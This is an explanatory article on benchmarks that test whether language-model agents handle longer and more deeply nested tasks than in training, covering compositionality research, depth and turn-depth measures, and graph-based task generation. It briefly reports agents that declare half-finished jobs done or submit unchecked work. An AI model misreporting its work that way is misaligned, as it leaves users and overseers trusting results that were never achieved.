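# Testing whether language-model agents can handle longer and more deeply nested tasks than they were trained on

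## What the benchmarks ask, and where the question came from

Tests of length and depth for language-model agents measure whether an agent that does well on tasks like those in its training still does well when the same steps form longer sequences or are nested inside one another. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. An agent is a language model that acts over several turns, calling tools or issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The tests use steps that the agent can already carry out one at a time, and vary how many steps a task needs and how they depend on one another. If an agent scored well on shallow tasks but poorly on deep ones, that would suggest it had learned particular patterns of steps without learning a general way to combine them. Philosophers and psychologists raised the same suspicion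 about neural networks in the 1980s, and much of the vocabulary dates from that debate.

### Agents, training and unfamiliar tasks

*Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a model that can explain how to book a flight with an agent that goes to the airline's website, fills in the forms and pays. To act as an agent, a model needs a harness, the software that passes it text, runs the tool calls it writes and returns the results. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, distinguishes the model from the harness because the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together.

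A model's training distribution is the mix of examples it learned from, including how often each kind occurred. Developers first train an agent's model on general text. They may then train it further on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), or let it attempt tasks, score the attempts and make the better ones more likely (reinforcement learning). A test is in-distribution if it uses new examples of the same kinds, and out-of-distribution if it differs from the training data in some stated respect. It matters which respect, because a task can be familiar in one way and new in another. An agent trained only on Delta's booking site faces new page layouts and a new pricing scheme when it has to use Frontier's. In a test of length or depth, the tools stay the same and only the number or arrangement of the steps changes.

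### Three tasks with four calls each

Suppose a user asks an agent for tomorrow's weather in Lisbon, Oslo, Rome and Cairo. The agent makes four calls to a weather service, and no call needs the result of another. A dependency graph has a dot for each step and an arrow from each step to every step that needs its result, so the graph for this task has four dots and no arrows. The task's length, its total number of operations, is four. Its depth, the number of operations on the longest chain in which each needs the result of the one before, is one, so the task is flat. Asking about forty cities would increase the length to forty but leave the depth at one.

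Now the user asks when the depot holding a parcel closes today. The agent searches the mailbox for the order number, gives that number to the shop's system to get a tracking number, gives the tracking number to the courier's system to find the depot, and looks up the depot's closing time. The graph is four dots in a row, joined by three arrows. In a chain like this, depth equals length, so both are four.

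An example of a nested task is finding out how long the drive is from Anna's office to the hotel where Ben is staying. The agent can use a route planner, but it needs both addresses. Anna's office address is in the address book. The agent can get the hotel's address from the map service, but only after finding the hotel's name in Ben's calendar. In the graph, one arrow runs from the address book to the route planner, and a second path runs from the calendar to the map service and then to the route planner. The task again takes four calls, and the longest chain has three. Finding the hotel's name is a subtask of finding its address, which is a subtask of planning the route. If the agent looks up Anna's office address first, it has to remember it while finding the hotel's address, then give both to the route planner.

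A plain count of tool calls gives four for all three tasks. An agent that has fetched four weather forecasts has not yet had to pass a single result from one call to the next, and an agent that has traced the parcel has never had to set one result aside while it worked out another. (For real software tasks, where one script can hold many commands, counting length and depth takes more care.)

### Systematicity and productivity

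Compositional generalisation means solving new combinations of parts learned in other combinations. The idea comes from the study of language, where the principle of compositionality holds that the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they fit together. The philosopher Zoltán Szabó divides it into two properties, and *CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) adapts his definitions for language models.

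Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Similarly, an agent that had learned to look up a hotel in a calendar and a phone number in an address book would be able to look up a hotel in an address book without further training.

Productivity concerns new expressions, which a language seems to allow without limit. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, made this testable by training networks on shorter sequences and testing them on longer ones. Depth tests address productivity in this narrower sense. If the question about the drive concerns the hotel of Ben's manager, the agent needs one more nested lookup, which raises the depth from three to four without introducing a new kind of problem.

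Productivity and systematic composition overlap, since a deeper task is also a new combination of known parts, but a network can have one without the other. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) argues that productivity does not by itself entail systematic composition, and describes networks that handled subtle grammatical patterns in new forms without convincing evidence that they followed rules. Success on deeper tasks is therefore evidence of productivity, but it does not settle whether an agent composes systematically.

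### Why one success proves little

An agent that answers the question about Ben's hotel may have worked out which calls to combine. Or it may have memorized the pattern "calendar, then map, then route" from thousands of training tasks and only filled in the names. The calls and the answer are the same in both cases.

A dispute over a more recent experiment shows how easily this happens. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on 100,000 small puzzles, each with its own invented language whose rules the network had to pick up from a few examples, and concluded that it generalised as systematically as people do. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) compared the puzzles by the operations they combined, ignoring which made-up word stood for which operation, and found that 179 of the 200 validation puzzles used a combination that had already occurred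 in training. The network's successes on those puzzles therefore cannot rule out that it relied on memory, though the overlap does not prove that it did. Woydt and colleagues also reran the trained network and found a puzzle on which it answered only 41% of the queries correctly, partly because it confused the invented words for "twice" and "thrice".

Extra depth helps here because a memorised pattern covers a fixed number of steps. A general procedure for resolving lookups applies to Ben's manager as it does to Ben, but a memorised three-step pattern doesn't cover the added step. This argument works only if the deeper pattern was missing from training, which is hard to establish for large language models. Schmidt and colleagues point out that many developers do not publish their pretraining data, and that published collections are so large that it is hard to check for more than exact text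 matches. For this reason, they tested only systematicity and not productivity. Depth tests cannot avoid the problem this way because they measure productivity. Failures are also ambiguous, since an agent that combines steps properly can still get one of many steps wrong.

### A short history of the question

The modern debate began in 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with artificial neural networks. Their main argument started from the observation that people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". If people memorized each whole sentence with its meaning, they could understand one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind builds its representations from reusable parts and processes them according to their structure, and that neural networks do neither. They also argued from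 productivity, but this requires the stronger assumption that human competence is unlimited, which nobody can demonstrate because, as Hupkes and colleagues note, human lives are finite. Tests on machines avoid this problem because they only need more levels of nesting than the training data had.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of the debate, presents the argument as a dilemma. Either networks cannot reproduce compositional behaviour, which makes them poor models of the mind, or they reproduce it by implementing a symbolic system, and the symbolic system is what explains the behaviour. The second possibility is a matter for philosophers of psychology, but the first predicts that networks will fail at particular tasks, which later researchers set about building.

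Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into sequences of actions. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time. When they split the commands between training and test at random, the best network translated 99.8% of the test commands correctly. When they trained on sequences of up to 22 actions and tested on sequences of 24 or more, the best result was 20.8%. In a third experiment, the training data included "jump" only by itself but the other verbs in every combination, and the networks were then tested on commands such as "jump twice". The best network translated 1.2% of these correctly.

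The networks failed on long sequences partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the output to the correct length, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Accuracy on "jump" also rose, to 88.4%, once training included 32 different commands that combined it with other words. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, disputed that SCAN necessarily tests strong generalisation. SCAN's grammar also has no recursion, meaning that phrases cannot be nested inside others of the same type to any depth, so even its long commands are not deeply nested.

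The COGS benchmark (Kim and Linzen, 2020) introduced tests of nesting. In it, a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. The training set stops at two levels of nesting, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and the test set runs from three levels to twelve. Networks scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence, but only 16–35% across all types of generalisation and almost zero on the more deeply nested sentences. A Transformer, the design behind today's language models, got 0% even at three to five levels, which people can follow. A version with five times as many parameters did no better overall. Most of the networks' successes came from putting a familiar word into a familiar structure, which *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) calls "smart template filling".

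Kim and Linzen's error analysis suggests that depth may not be the only cause of the failure. In 90.3% of the errors on deeper sentences, the network ended its output too soon, and the correct outputs ran to 480 tokens (words or symbols), while the longest in training had 153. COGS nests two constructions: clauses, as in the sentence about Emma, and phrases of place, as in "the ball in the bottle on the table". The networks got some of the deeper sentences right only with phrases of place. One of the older recurrent networks scored 2% on those sentences but 68% on long outputs of a familiar kind, so nesting probably lowered its accuracy in addition to any effect of length. The Transformer scored only 13% on long familiar outputs, so length alone could account for most of its drop in accuracy.

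Not every network failed. Hupkes and colleagues describe earlier recurrent networks that handled nested arithmetic longer and deeper than their training examples, though accuracy fell quickly as the expressions grew. *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations* (2023) reports high accuracy on COGS's deeper sentences from a specially designed model that, unlike earlier successful models, did not use tree structures. The failures were specific to particular designs and training methods, which is a weaker conclusion than Fodor and Pylyshyn's.

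All these networks learned only from the benchmark's own training set. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead fine-tuned models that had already trained on general text. The models had between 244 million and 64 billion parameters, and were tested on two tasks: deciding whether a string of bits holds an odd or even number of ones, and finding the final value of a variable in a short program. Accuracy was near perfect at the lengths used in training and dropped rapidly beyond them, regardless of model size. In the program task, the length of the longest chain of dependencies predicted difficulty better than the number of operations. The model handled programs with more operations than any in training, as long as the chain stayed within the range seen in training. The weather question and the parcel question differ in the same way,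 although the model here called no tools.

Anil and colleagues also found that putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with every intermediate step written out, helped a large model handle longer problems. After seeing examples with only a few coin flips, the model could follow the same procedure through 20. Models fine-tuned on written-out steps still failed on longer problems.

### Why agents raised the question again

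Agents normally write out their steps, and each tool result comes back as text that the model can reread. This is close to the condition under which Anil and colleagues saw improvement, so the older failures may not carry over to agents. But developers also fine-tune agents on records of solved tasks, and fine-tuning did not help in the earlier work. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ask the modern form of the question, which is what happens when a model trained on shallow searches, with few levels of choices to explore, is given a deeper one. They add that the usual measures, the probability a model gives to a text or a count of right and wrong answers, do not measure how far the structure of the test differs from that of the training data.

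There was also a practical reason. Chen and colleagues describe models that solve very hard problems in a single step but, on a task lasting hours, lose track of an earlier decision or declare a half-finished job done. In response, researchers built many benchmarks of long tasks, and most of them reported length as the number of turns an agent took. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) checked 734 such tasks, in which an agent types commands into a computer terminal. They told two models how many turns they had and stopped them at the limit. Of the automatically generated tasks that the models could solve, 94% needed no more than three turns. An agent can put any number of independent operations into a single script, and in many of these tasks it sent all its commands in the first turn and never read any output.

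## How length and depth are measured

A nested task forms a tree. The values that the solver starts with are the leaves, each operation uses the results of the branches below it, and the final answer comes out at the root. Brackets in arithmetic show such a tree directly. Here are two ways to add the numbers from 1 to 8:

- One-sided: ((((((1 + 2) + 3) + 4) + 5) + 6) + 7) + 8
- Balanced: ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + ((5 + 6) + (7 + 8))

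Each expression has seven plus signs, so both have length seven. Depth is the number of additions on the longest path from a leaf to the root. The one-sided expression has depth seven because each addition after the first uses the previous total. The balanced expression has depth three because a solver can add the four pairs in any order, combine the results into two larger sums, and then add those.

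### Pending load

The two trees also differ in pending load, which is the number of unfinished results that a solver must hold at once. In the one-sided expression, the solver never holds more than two values, the running total and the next number. In the balanced expression, the left half comes to 10, which the solver must hold while it works on the right half. There it adds 5 and 6 to get 11, which it must also hold. When it picks up 7 and 8, it is holding four values: 10, 11, 7 and 8.

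The Strahler number gives the same count. Each leaf is numbered 1. Where two branches meet, the result is the larger of their numbers, or one more than either if they are equal. In the one-sided tree, the first addition joins two leaves and gets 2. Each later addition joins a branch numbered 2 to a leaf numbered 1, so the number stays at 2 up to the root. In the balanced tree, equal branches meet every time, so the number rises from 1 to 2, 3 and then 4. The one-sided tree therefore needs half as much memory as the balanced tree, even though it is more than twice as deep.

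The rule works because the solver can choose which branch to finish first. Suppose one branch needs four slots and the other needs three. If the solver does the larger branch first, it then needs one slot to keep the result and three for the smaller branch, so four slots are enough. If both branches need four, the solver needs a fifth slot in either order, because it has to keep the first result while working on the second branch. The Strahler number is therefore the number of slots needed with the best order, and a solver that starts with the smaller branch may need more.

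*On the complexity of computing Strahler numbers* (2025) traces the idea to hydrology, where Horton used it in 1945 to define the order of a river. Ershov later showed that the Strahler number equals the smallest number of registers, a processor's storage slots, needed to evaluate an arithmetic expression. The 2025 paper counts a leaf as 0, so the two trees get 1 and 3, which is how many intermediate totals a solver holds for each if it can read the original numbers off the page when it needs them.

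A one-sided tree can have any depth without its pending load rising above 2. Each extra slot of load roughly doubles the minimum length, so a load of 10 takes at least 511 additions. The load is a less strict limit for an agent than for a processor, because earlier results usually stay in text that the model can reread, although the harness may shorten that text. Chen and colleagues treat the number of sequential steps in a task, the amount of text a model can take in at once and the persistence of information between steps as independent properties. A harness can carry a long task through a short context by summarising earlier steps, but it may lose a result that a later step needs.

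### Depth in tool calls

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) defines depth the same way for tool calls and adds breadth, the number of calls divided by the depth. One of its questions is whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. Answering it takes four calls: one to look up Google, two to get from Instagram to its parent company, and one to compare the two companies. The longest chain has three calls, so the breadth is 4/3. The question about the drive to Ben's hotel has the same structure. The four weather forecasts have a breadth of 4, and the parcel question has a breadth of 1.

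Other benchmarks use "depth" differently. *TIER* (2026) introduces DepthBench, a set of 1,710 queries sorted by "composition depth", meaning the number of calls, from zero to six. By that measure, the weather question is as deep as the parcel question. A drop in accuracy from one DepthBench level to the next could therefore come from length, depth or both. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, distinguishes the two. Several workers act in parallel, and the benchmark counts the steps on the critical path separately from the total steps of all workers. The critical path only approximates the depth of the whole task, because it leaves out the planner's reasoning and the calls that combine the workers' results.

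Even with a fixed definition, a task can have more than one depth. Addition gives the same answer however the numbers are grouped, so a solver can regroup the one-sided sum, which has depth seven as written, and finish at depth three. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, name this as one source of ambiguity in measuring depth. Another is the level of description. If the map service offered a single call that found Ben's hotel and planned the route, the question about the drive would lose most of its depth. Koplow and colleagues conclude that the depth of an ordinary problem stated in words is ill-defined, so they built logic puzzles with only one path to the solution.

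The depth of the dependency graph also does not determine how often an agent has to stop and read results. Otani and colleagues compared agents that chose one call at a time with agents that planned every call first and replanned only if a call failed. The full plan uses placeholders for the outputs of earlier steps, so the agent can write the second call before it knows the result of the first. The two approaches were about equally accurate across the depths and breadths tested, but full planning used one-third to one-half as many tokens. The tasks were well-defined questions over databases and documents, where the agent could foresee what kind of result each call would return.

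### Work and turn depth

A terminal gives an agent even more freedom to combine steps. One reply can contain a script with loops and conditions, and the script can pass the result of one command to the next without returning it to the model. If the parcel question's four lookups were terminal commands with familiar output, an agent could run them all in one turn. Huang and colleagues therefore measure terminal tasks by two quantities taken from parallel computing, work and depth. Their depth counts turns, so "turn depth" is a clearer name.

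The work of a task is the fewest lines of commands needed to complete it when the solver already knows the state of the environment. Each line the solver writes into a file also counts. Looking around and recovering from errors therefore add no work.

Turn depth is the fewest turns that are enough when the solver does not know the details of the environment. Huang and colleagues write it as

D* = min over π of [ max over e of n(π, e) ]

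Here π is a strategy, a rule for choosing the next batch of commands based on the instructions and the output so far. The letter e is a possible starting state, and n(π, e) is the number of turns the strategy needs from that state. The possible states differ only in details that the instructions leave open, such as the contents of a file or the version of a program. The formula takes the largest number of turns each strategy needs across these states, then picks the strategy for which that number is smallest.

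Turn depth is measured in the worst case so that lucky guesses don't lower it. Suppose an agent has to connect to a service whose port number is in a settings file. Always trying port 8080 sometimes succeeds in one turn, but it fails if the file lists another port. A script that reads the number from the file and then connects works for every port, so the turn depth is one, even though the connection depends on the number read. If the file might have a format that the agent cannot anticipate, the agent has to look at the file before writing the next command, and the turn depth is two.

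A script can branch only on outcomes the model wrote it to handle, so an unfamiliar error message usually requires another turn. The definition also includes turns the agent spends waiting for a slow command or reading output too long to show at once.

### Turn-capped evaluation

Huang and colleagues estimate work and turn depth because nobody can try every strategy on every possible state. For work, they count the lines of the reference solution, excluding blank lines and comments. For turn depth, they look for the smallest turn limit under which a model still completes the task.

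DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive open-weight model, first attempts the task twice with no cap beyond the harness's 150-turn limit. If both attempts fail, the task gets no estimate. Otherwise, the model tries the task again under caps of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns, in increasing order, with up to two attempts at each. Only caps below the fewest turns taken by a passing initial attempt are used. The instructions state the cap and advise the agent to batch its commands. The harness stops the agent when it reaches the cap, and the checks grade the state it left behind. The first cap with a passing attempt is the model's estimate.

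A second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, then tries the caps below this estimate, again with up to two attempts at each. Suppose DeepSeek passes a task in seven turns without a cap, fails under caps of 1 and 2, and passes under a cap of 3. GLM would then try 1 and 2. If it failed at 1 but passed at 2, the task's turn depth would be 2. If no model passed under any cap below seven, the estimate would be 10, the next cap on the list. The scale is coarse at the upper end, where it jumps from 40 to 80.

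The method requires models to combine their commands when they learn of the cap on turns. Huang and colleagues checked this with two kinds of artificial task. One had ten independent steps, and the other had a chain of ten steps, each needing the previous answer, with all the steps written out in a plain file from the start. Under a cap of three turns, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash passed all 12 runs on these tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an earlier model that worked through the steps one or two turns at a time, passed none. The researchers also built a control task in which each step's instructions were encrypted with the answer to the step before, which forced the agent to stop and read. No model passed a six-step version within three turns.

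The chain of ten steps has a depth of ten in its dependency graph but a turn depth of at most three. The estimate also depends on the model used, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone would have made both kinds of task look much deeper.

Telling a model about a limit does not always help it. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, gave small open models programs to repair under a token limit. Enforcing a medium limit without mentioning it lowered the share of successful repairs by 20 percentage points. Stating the limit did no better than adding an unrelated sentence of the same length (success rate 2.8 points lower, 95% confidence interval 6.2 lower to 0.7 higher). The unrelated sentence raised success by 7.2 points compared with adding nothing, so without that control, stating the limit would have appeared to help. These agents had to submit one complete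 program per turn and could not merge turns as a terminal agent can. Even so, the result is a reason to test each measuring model for batching, as Huang and colleagues did, rather than assume that a stated cap is enough.

### The audit of existing terminal tasks

Huang and colleagues audited 734 tasks from six datasets. Language models generated four of the datasets (TMax, FACET, SETA and RST), and people wrote or reviewed the other two (Terminal-Bench 2.0 and TerminalWorld-Verified). The last four columns of the table cover only tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved in at least one uncapped attempt.

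| Dataset | Sampled | Solved | Median turns without a cap | Median turn depth | Turn depth of 3 or less | Median work (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 100 | 94 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 58 |
| FACET | 210 | 53 | 7 | 2 | 92% | 204 |
| SETA | 100 | 91 | 5 | 1 | 98% | 25 |
| RST | 200 | 58 | 7 | 2 | 79% | 119 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 | 37 | 8 | 1 | 89% | 44 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | 85 | 68 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |

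Of the 296 generated tasks that were solved, 278 (94%) passed within three turns. In TMax and SETA, nearly nine in ten passed in a single turn. The generated tasks had a median work of 68 lines, four times the median for tasks from people, but a slightly smaller share needed five turns or more (6% against 10%). Automatic generation mostly added commands that an agent could send together. RST is a partial exception. It extends a finished task over several rounds, and 21% of its solved tasks had a turn depth of at least five.

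Dataset builders publish turn counts much higher than the median turn depth, which was 1 or 2 in both *Tmax* and *FACET*. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) report a mean of 16.3 turns for their tasks, using Gemini-3-Flash-Preview in their own harness. In *FACET*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 11.86 for theirs and attribute it to workflows with several dependent operations.

Part of this gap comes from the setup. Shi and colleagues also measured TMax, using a harness called terminus-2, and got a mean of 11.14 turns. The discrepancy is larger for Endless Terminals, an older dataset, for which Ivison and colleagues report 15.7 turns and Shi and colleagues report 4.53. TMax and Endless Terminals are therefore about equally long in the first comparison, but TMax is more than twice as long in the second. For FACET, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took a mean of 10.1 turns over all the sampled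 tasks, solved or not, which roughly matches the published count. Agents take about that many turns on these tasks when nothing stops them, but they can usually finish in far fewer.

A task with low turn depth can still require a lot of thought. When models solved a task in one turn, they worked out in advance what they would otherwise have checked by looking at the environment, and they wrote about twice as many tokens as they did without a cap on turns. Across the audit, though, capped runs issued almost the same number of command lines as uncapped ones. In *CalibForge* (2026), the same model took fewer steps on CalibForge's own tasks than on tasks from the dataset CLI-Gym (a median of 21 against 28) but produced more thinking tokens (5,300 against 4,000).

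### Whether turn depth predicts difficulty

If turn depth measures something that makes tasks hard for agents, other models should fail more often on tasks with greater turn depth. Huang and colleagues tested this with public results for the two human-curated datasets. They used a rank partial correlation, which replaces each measurement with its rank, removes the linear effect of a third quantity and correlates what is left. A value of −1 would mean that pass rates always fall as turn depth rises, and a value of 0 would mean no such relation.

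With work held constant, the correlation between turn depth and the pass rate was −0.31 over the 105 solved tasks, and −0.49 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone. With turn depth held constant, the ordinary turn count had no detectable relation to the pass rate (+0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to +0.26). Turn depth was also consistent with the difficulty ratings given by the people who wrote Terminal-Bench 2.0. Of the 11 sampled tasks they rated hard, nine needed at least two turns, compared with eight of the 28 they rated easy or medium. Difficulty labels that models assigned while generating tasks barely correlated with pass rates (−0.07 to −0.11).

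This correlation may be circular. If DeepSeek often fails a task, it can fail twice by chance even at a sufficient cap, which raises the task's estimate, and other models may find the same task hard for unrelated reasons. Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis on tasks that DeepSeek had passed in both uncapped attempts, where such chance failures should be rare. The correlation for the human-curated sets strengthened to −0.43.

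The relation is still moderate, and it does not hold for every kind of deep task. Huang and colleagues divided the human-curated tasks into four groups by whether work and turn depth were high or low, with only two turns needed to count as high depth. Tasks high in both were clearly harder, but tasks with high turn depth and low work were no harder than those low in both. Most tasks in these datasets need only one turn, so the comparison is mainly between tasks that require reading some output and tasks that require reading none.

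### Building 105 deeper tasks

To create tasks with more turn depth, Huang and colleagues started from 136 environments containing real software. A language model worked inside each environment and wrote the task as it went, whereas other methods lay out a graph of steps first. The model chose an overall goal and split it into segments, usually six. For each segment, it wrote an instruction, carried it out, and then wrote a solution and checks based on what the software had done. The next segment started from the resulting state.

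Every segment contains a key step where the usual approach fails in a way the agent can discover only by running it. In the third segment of one task, the agent has to make a plugin for a virtual private network work with a newer version of the program that loads it. Copying the file into the newer version's directory produces no error, but the program looks for plugins somewhere else, and the agent finds this out only by trying to load the plugin. In the fourth segment, the agent packs the installation into an archive. The archive unpacks without errors on another machine, but the installation does not work there because some files contain absolute paths. The task has a turn depth of 40 but only 162 lines of work.

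The researchers accepted 105 tasks, which cost about $1.08 each to generate. They tested the links between segments by removing a key step from one segment of the reference solution and running the rest. That segment's checks then failed in 99% of cases, as they should. The following segment failed in 421 of 500 cases, so in about one case in six it did not depend on the removed step.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 54 of the 105 tasks. All 54 had a turn depth of at least 10, and 44 had a depth of at least 40. Their median work was 315 lines. The software alone does not explain the depth, because the researchers could measure an older task in 35 of the environments, and 26 of those older tasks passed in a single turn.

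The agents received these tasks one segment at a time, which forces at least one turn per segment and might have inflated the measurements in other ways. To check, Huang and colleagues merged the segments of 25 tasks into a single instruction and measured them again. They report that turn depth did not decrease for 17 of the 25 (68%), but that count includes nine merged tasks that DeepSeek no longer solved within the original cap. Those failures could mean that the merged version needs more turns, or that a long instruction with many requirements is harder to follow. Of the 16 tasks DeepSeek solved, eight kept the same turn depth, seven dropped by one cap and one dropped by two. Delivery in segments may therefore account for some of the measured depth, but probably not most of it, since a drop of one cap from 40 still leaves 20.

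Six models attempted each new task twice, with the harness's 150-turn cap as the only turn limit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of its runs, GPT-6.1 Sol 44%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 40%, MiMo-V2.6-Flash 30%, GPT-6 Luna 20% and GLM-5.3-Flash 17%. A run had to pass every segment, so small differences per segment grew into large ones over the whole task. Claude's figure excludes 15 tasks with no valid result, mostly because a safety filter refused the requests, and GPT-6.1 Sol's excludes seven for similar reasons. On 29 of the 90 tasks for which all six models had results, no model passed.

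Some failures had little to do with long chains of dependent steps. GPT-6 Luna submitted its work within three turns, without checking it, in 18% of its runs, and GLM-5.3-Flash did the same in 20%. GLM-5.3-Flash broke its terminal session in another 13%, often by setting the shell to exit at the first error. MiMo-V2.6-Flash ran out of time or turns in a third of its runs.

### Weaknesses of the measure

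The estimate depends on which models are used to make it. Adding GLM-5.3-Flash to DeepSeek lowered the estimate for 40 of the 160 existing tasks that GLM-5.3-Flash tried. Of the 40 tasks that DeepSeek alone had placed at five turns or more, 11 fell below five. A third model might lower other estimates. The order of the tasks changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the estimates before and after, so comparisons between datasets are more reliable than the value for any one task. The estimate can also be too low, because the models face only one starting state and may guess a detail that they should have had to look up.

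Tasks that DeepSeek could not solve have no measured value. This affects the audit's headline result more than the 94% suggests, because 314 of the 610 sampled generated tasks went unsolved. Most of these came from FACET and RST, the two generated datasets with the most work per task. The unsolved tasks may be deeper than the solved ones. Attempts on them were not especially long, since the average over all sampled tasks was between 6 and 13 turns in every existing dataset. This does not rule out greater depth, because an agent that wrongly believes it has finished also stops early. Huang and colleagues also drew mainly on tasks that some model had already passed, and excluded tasks that needed graphics processors or large downloads. They did not audit CLI-Gym, which had the highest turn count, 43.8, in the comparison by Ivison and colleagues.

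The same task can also need a different number of turns in different harnesses. Terminus-2 shows at most 10,000 bytes of output after each turn and lets an agent wait at most 60 seconds for a command. The TMax harness waits up to 120 seconds, and the SETA harness shows only 1,000 characters. In the 11 human-curated tasks with a turn depth of at least five, the main uses of turns included waiting, reading, and recovering from misleading defaults and damaged files. A slow installation followed by a long log can therefore raise turn depth without adding any operation that uses an earlier result. A script with ten chained operations may add only one turn.

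## How tasks of chosen depth are generated and checked

Huang and colleagues wrote their terminal tasks first and measured their depth afterwards. Other researchers first specify a dependency graph, which a program turns into a task with a known answer. The program can produce as many tasks as the researchers want and vary one property, such as the length of the longest dependency chain, while holding the others fixed.

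### Building a task from a graph

Suppose a researcher wants a task with four operations, a depth of three and a merge of two branches. The setting is an old hotel with a locked safe.

1. The program draws the graph, starting from the end. The last operation needs two results. One comes from a single operation, and the other comes from a chain of two.
2. It assigns a tool to each operation so that outputs fit inputs. A guest register turns a name into a room number, and a key cabinet turns a room number into a key number. On the other branch, a catalogue turns the title of a painting into an inventory number. The safe adds the key number and the inventory number to get its code.
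3. It fills in the starting values, a guest called Vera and a painting called *Harbour*, along with the entries in the register, the cabinet and the catalogue.
4. It runs the tools in order. Vera's room is 12, the key to room 12 has the number 35, and the painting has the inventory number 20. The code is 55, which the program stores as the correct answer.
5. It writes the instruction, or has a language model write it: "Find the code of the safe from the key to Vera's room and the painting *Harbour*." The instruction gives the starting values but no intermediate results.
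6. It tests whether an agent could reach 55 without one of the four tools.

The last step is necessary because the graph alone does not guarantee a depth of three. If the cabinet held only one key, the agent could read its number without looking up Vera's room, and the depth would fall to two. A badly chosen operation can also let an agent get a step wrong and still reach the right answer. If the safe used the greatest common divisor of the two numbers instead of their sum, the code would be 5, and an agent that took key 45 by mistake would also get 5.

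### Making sure that every step counts

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell et al., 2025) avoids both problems by using functions that don't calculate anything. Each function has a made-up name, such as func_yep, and a random three-digit number as its correct output. It returns that number only if the agent supplies the exact values required, which the agent has to get from earlier functions. For any other values, it returns a random wrong number. An agent that skips a function therefore has almost no chance of finding the final value.

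*ArbiGraph* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool to link existing problems, such as mathematics questions and short Python programs to trace. The agent reports its earlier answers to the tool, which returns the input for the next problem. If a reported answer is wrong, the tool returns a different input with a different correct answer, so the mistake carries through to the next problem. Feeding an answer directly into the next problem would often require converting it, which can hide mistakes. Rounding, for example, can turn a right answer and a wrong one into the same input. The tool can link almost any problems with checkable answers, but the agent only has to keep and report its earlier answers, not use them in solving the next problem.

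Another way to test a step is to remove it. Huang and colleagues ran their solutions without the key steps. They also confirmed that the checks for 601 of 602 segments fail before the segment's solution runs. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) applies the same idea to mazes. Its program removes a mechanism and flags it as decorative if the maze still has a solution. The program also confirms that the agent cannot reach a mechanism before operating the previous one in the chain.

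*Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (Jing, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing benchmark tasks and adds dependencies while keeping the goal the same. In one original task, the agent has to match customer, bank and invoice records that it can read from three files. In the modified version, it has to query links, prepare exports and rebuild an index before it can see the same records. A program replays each change, confirms that the agent can still recover everything, and rejects the change if the original files remain directly readable.

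On 105 tasks from the benchmark Claw-Eval-Live, the success rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 83% to 6% after these changes. When Jing and colleagues removed the added dependencies from 15 of the modified tasks, success on those rose from 0% to 100%. The dependencies clearly caused the failures, but perhaps only by using up the agent's turns. The agent took an average of 50 turns with the dependencies, which was the limit, and 19 without them.

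### Chains and branches

In a chain, length and depth rise together, so a drop in accuracy could come from either. A branching graph lets researchers set them separately. Maekawa and colleagues' program first lays out a path of the required depth, then attaches the remaining functions as extra inputs without lengthening the longest path. They measure depth by counting the arrows in the path, which is one less than the number of operations, so the depths below are converted to operations.

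With ten required functions, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of tasks at a depth of two but fewer than 30% at depths from five to nine. GPT-5 and two other models did slightly better again when the graph was a pure chain or nearly one. Maekawa and colleagues suggest this is because fewer branches leave fewer decisions at each step. A pure chain also keeps the pending load low.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways to lengthen an existing task. Depth extension inserts steps that even the best solution cannot skip, and breadth extension combines independent tasks. They measure both on a single scale, "compositional depth", although combining independent tasks need not lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps. They recommend depth extension for databases and operating systems, and breadth extension for websites and robots. If researchers follow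 this advice, a difference in agents' performance between databases and websites could come from the kind of extension as well as the setting.

### Distractors and hidden information

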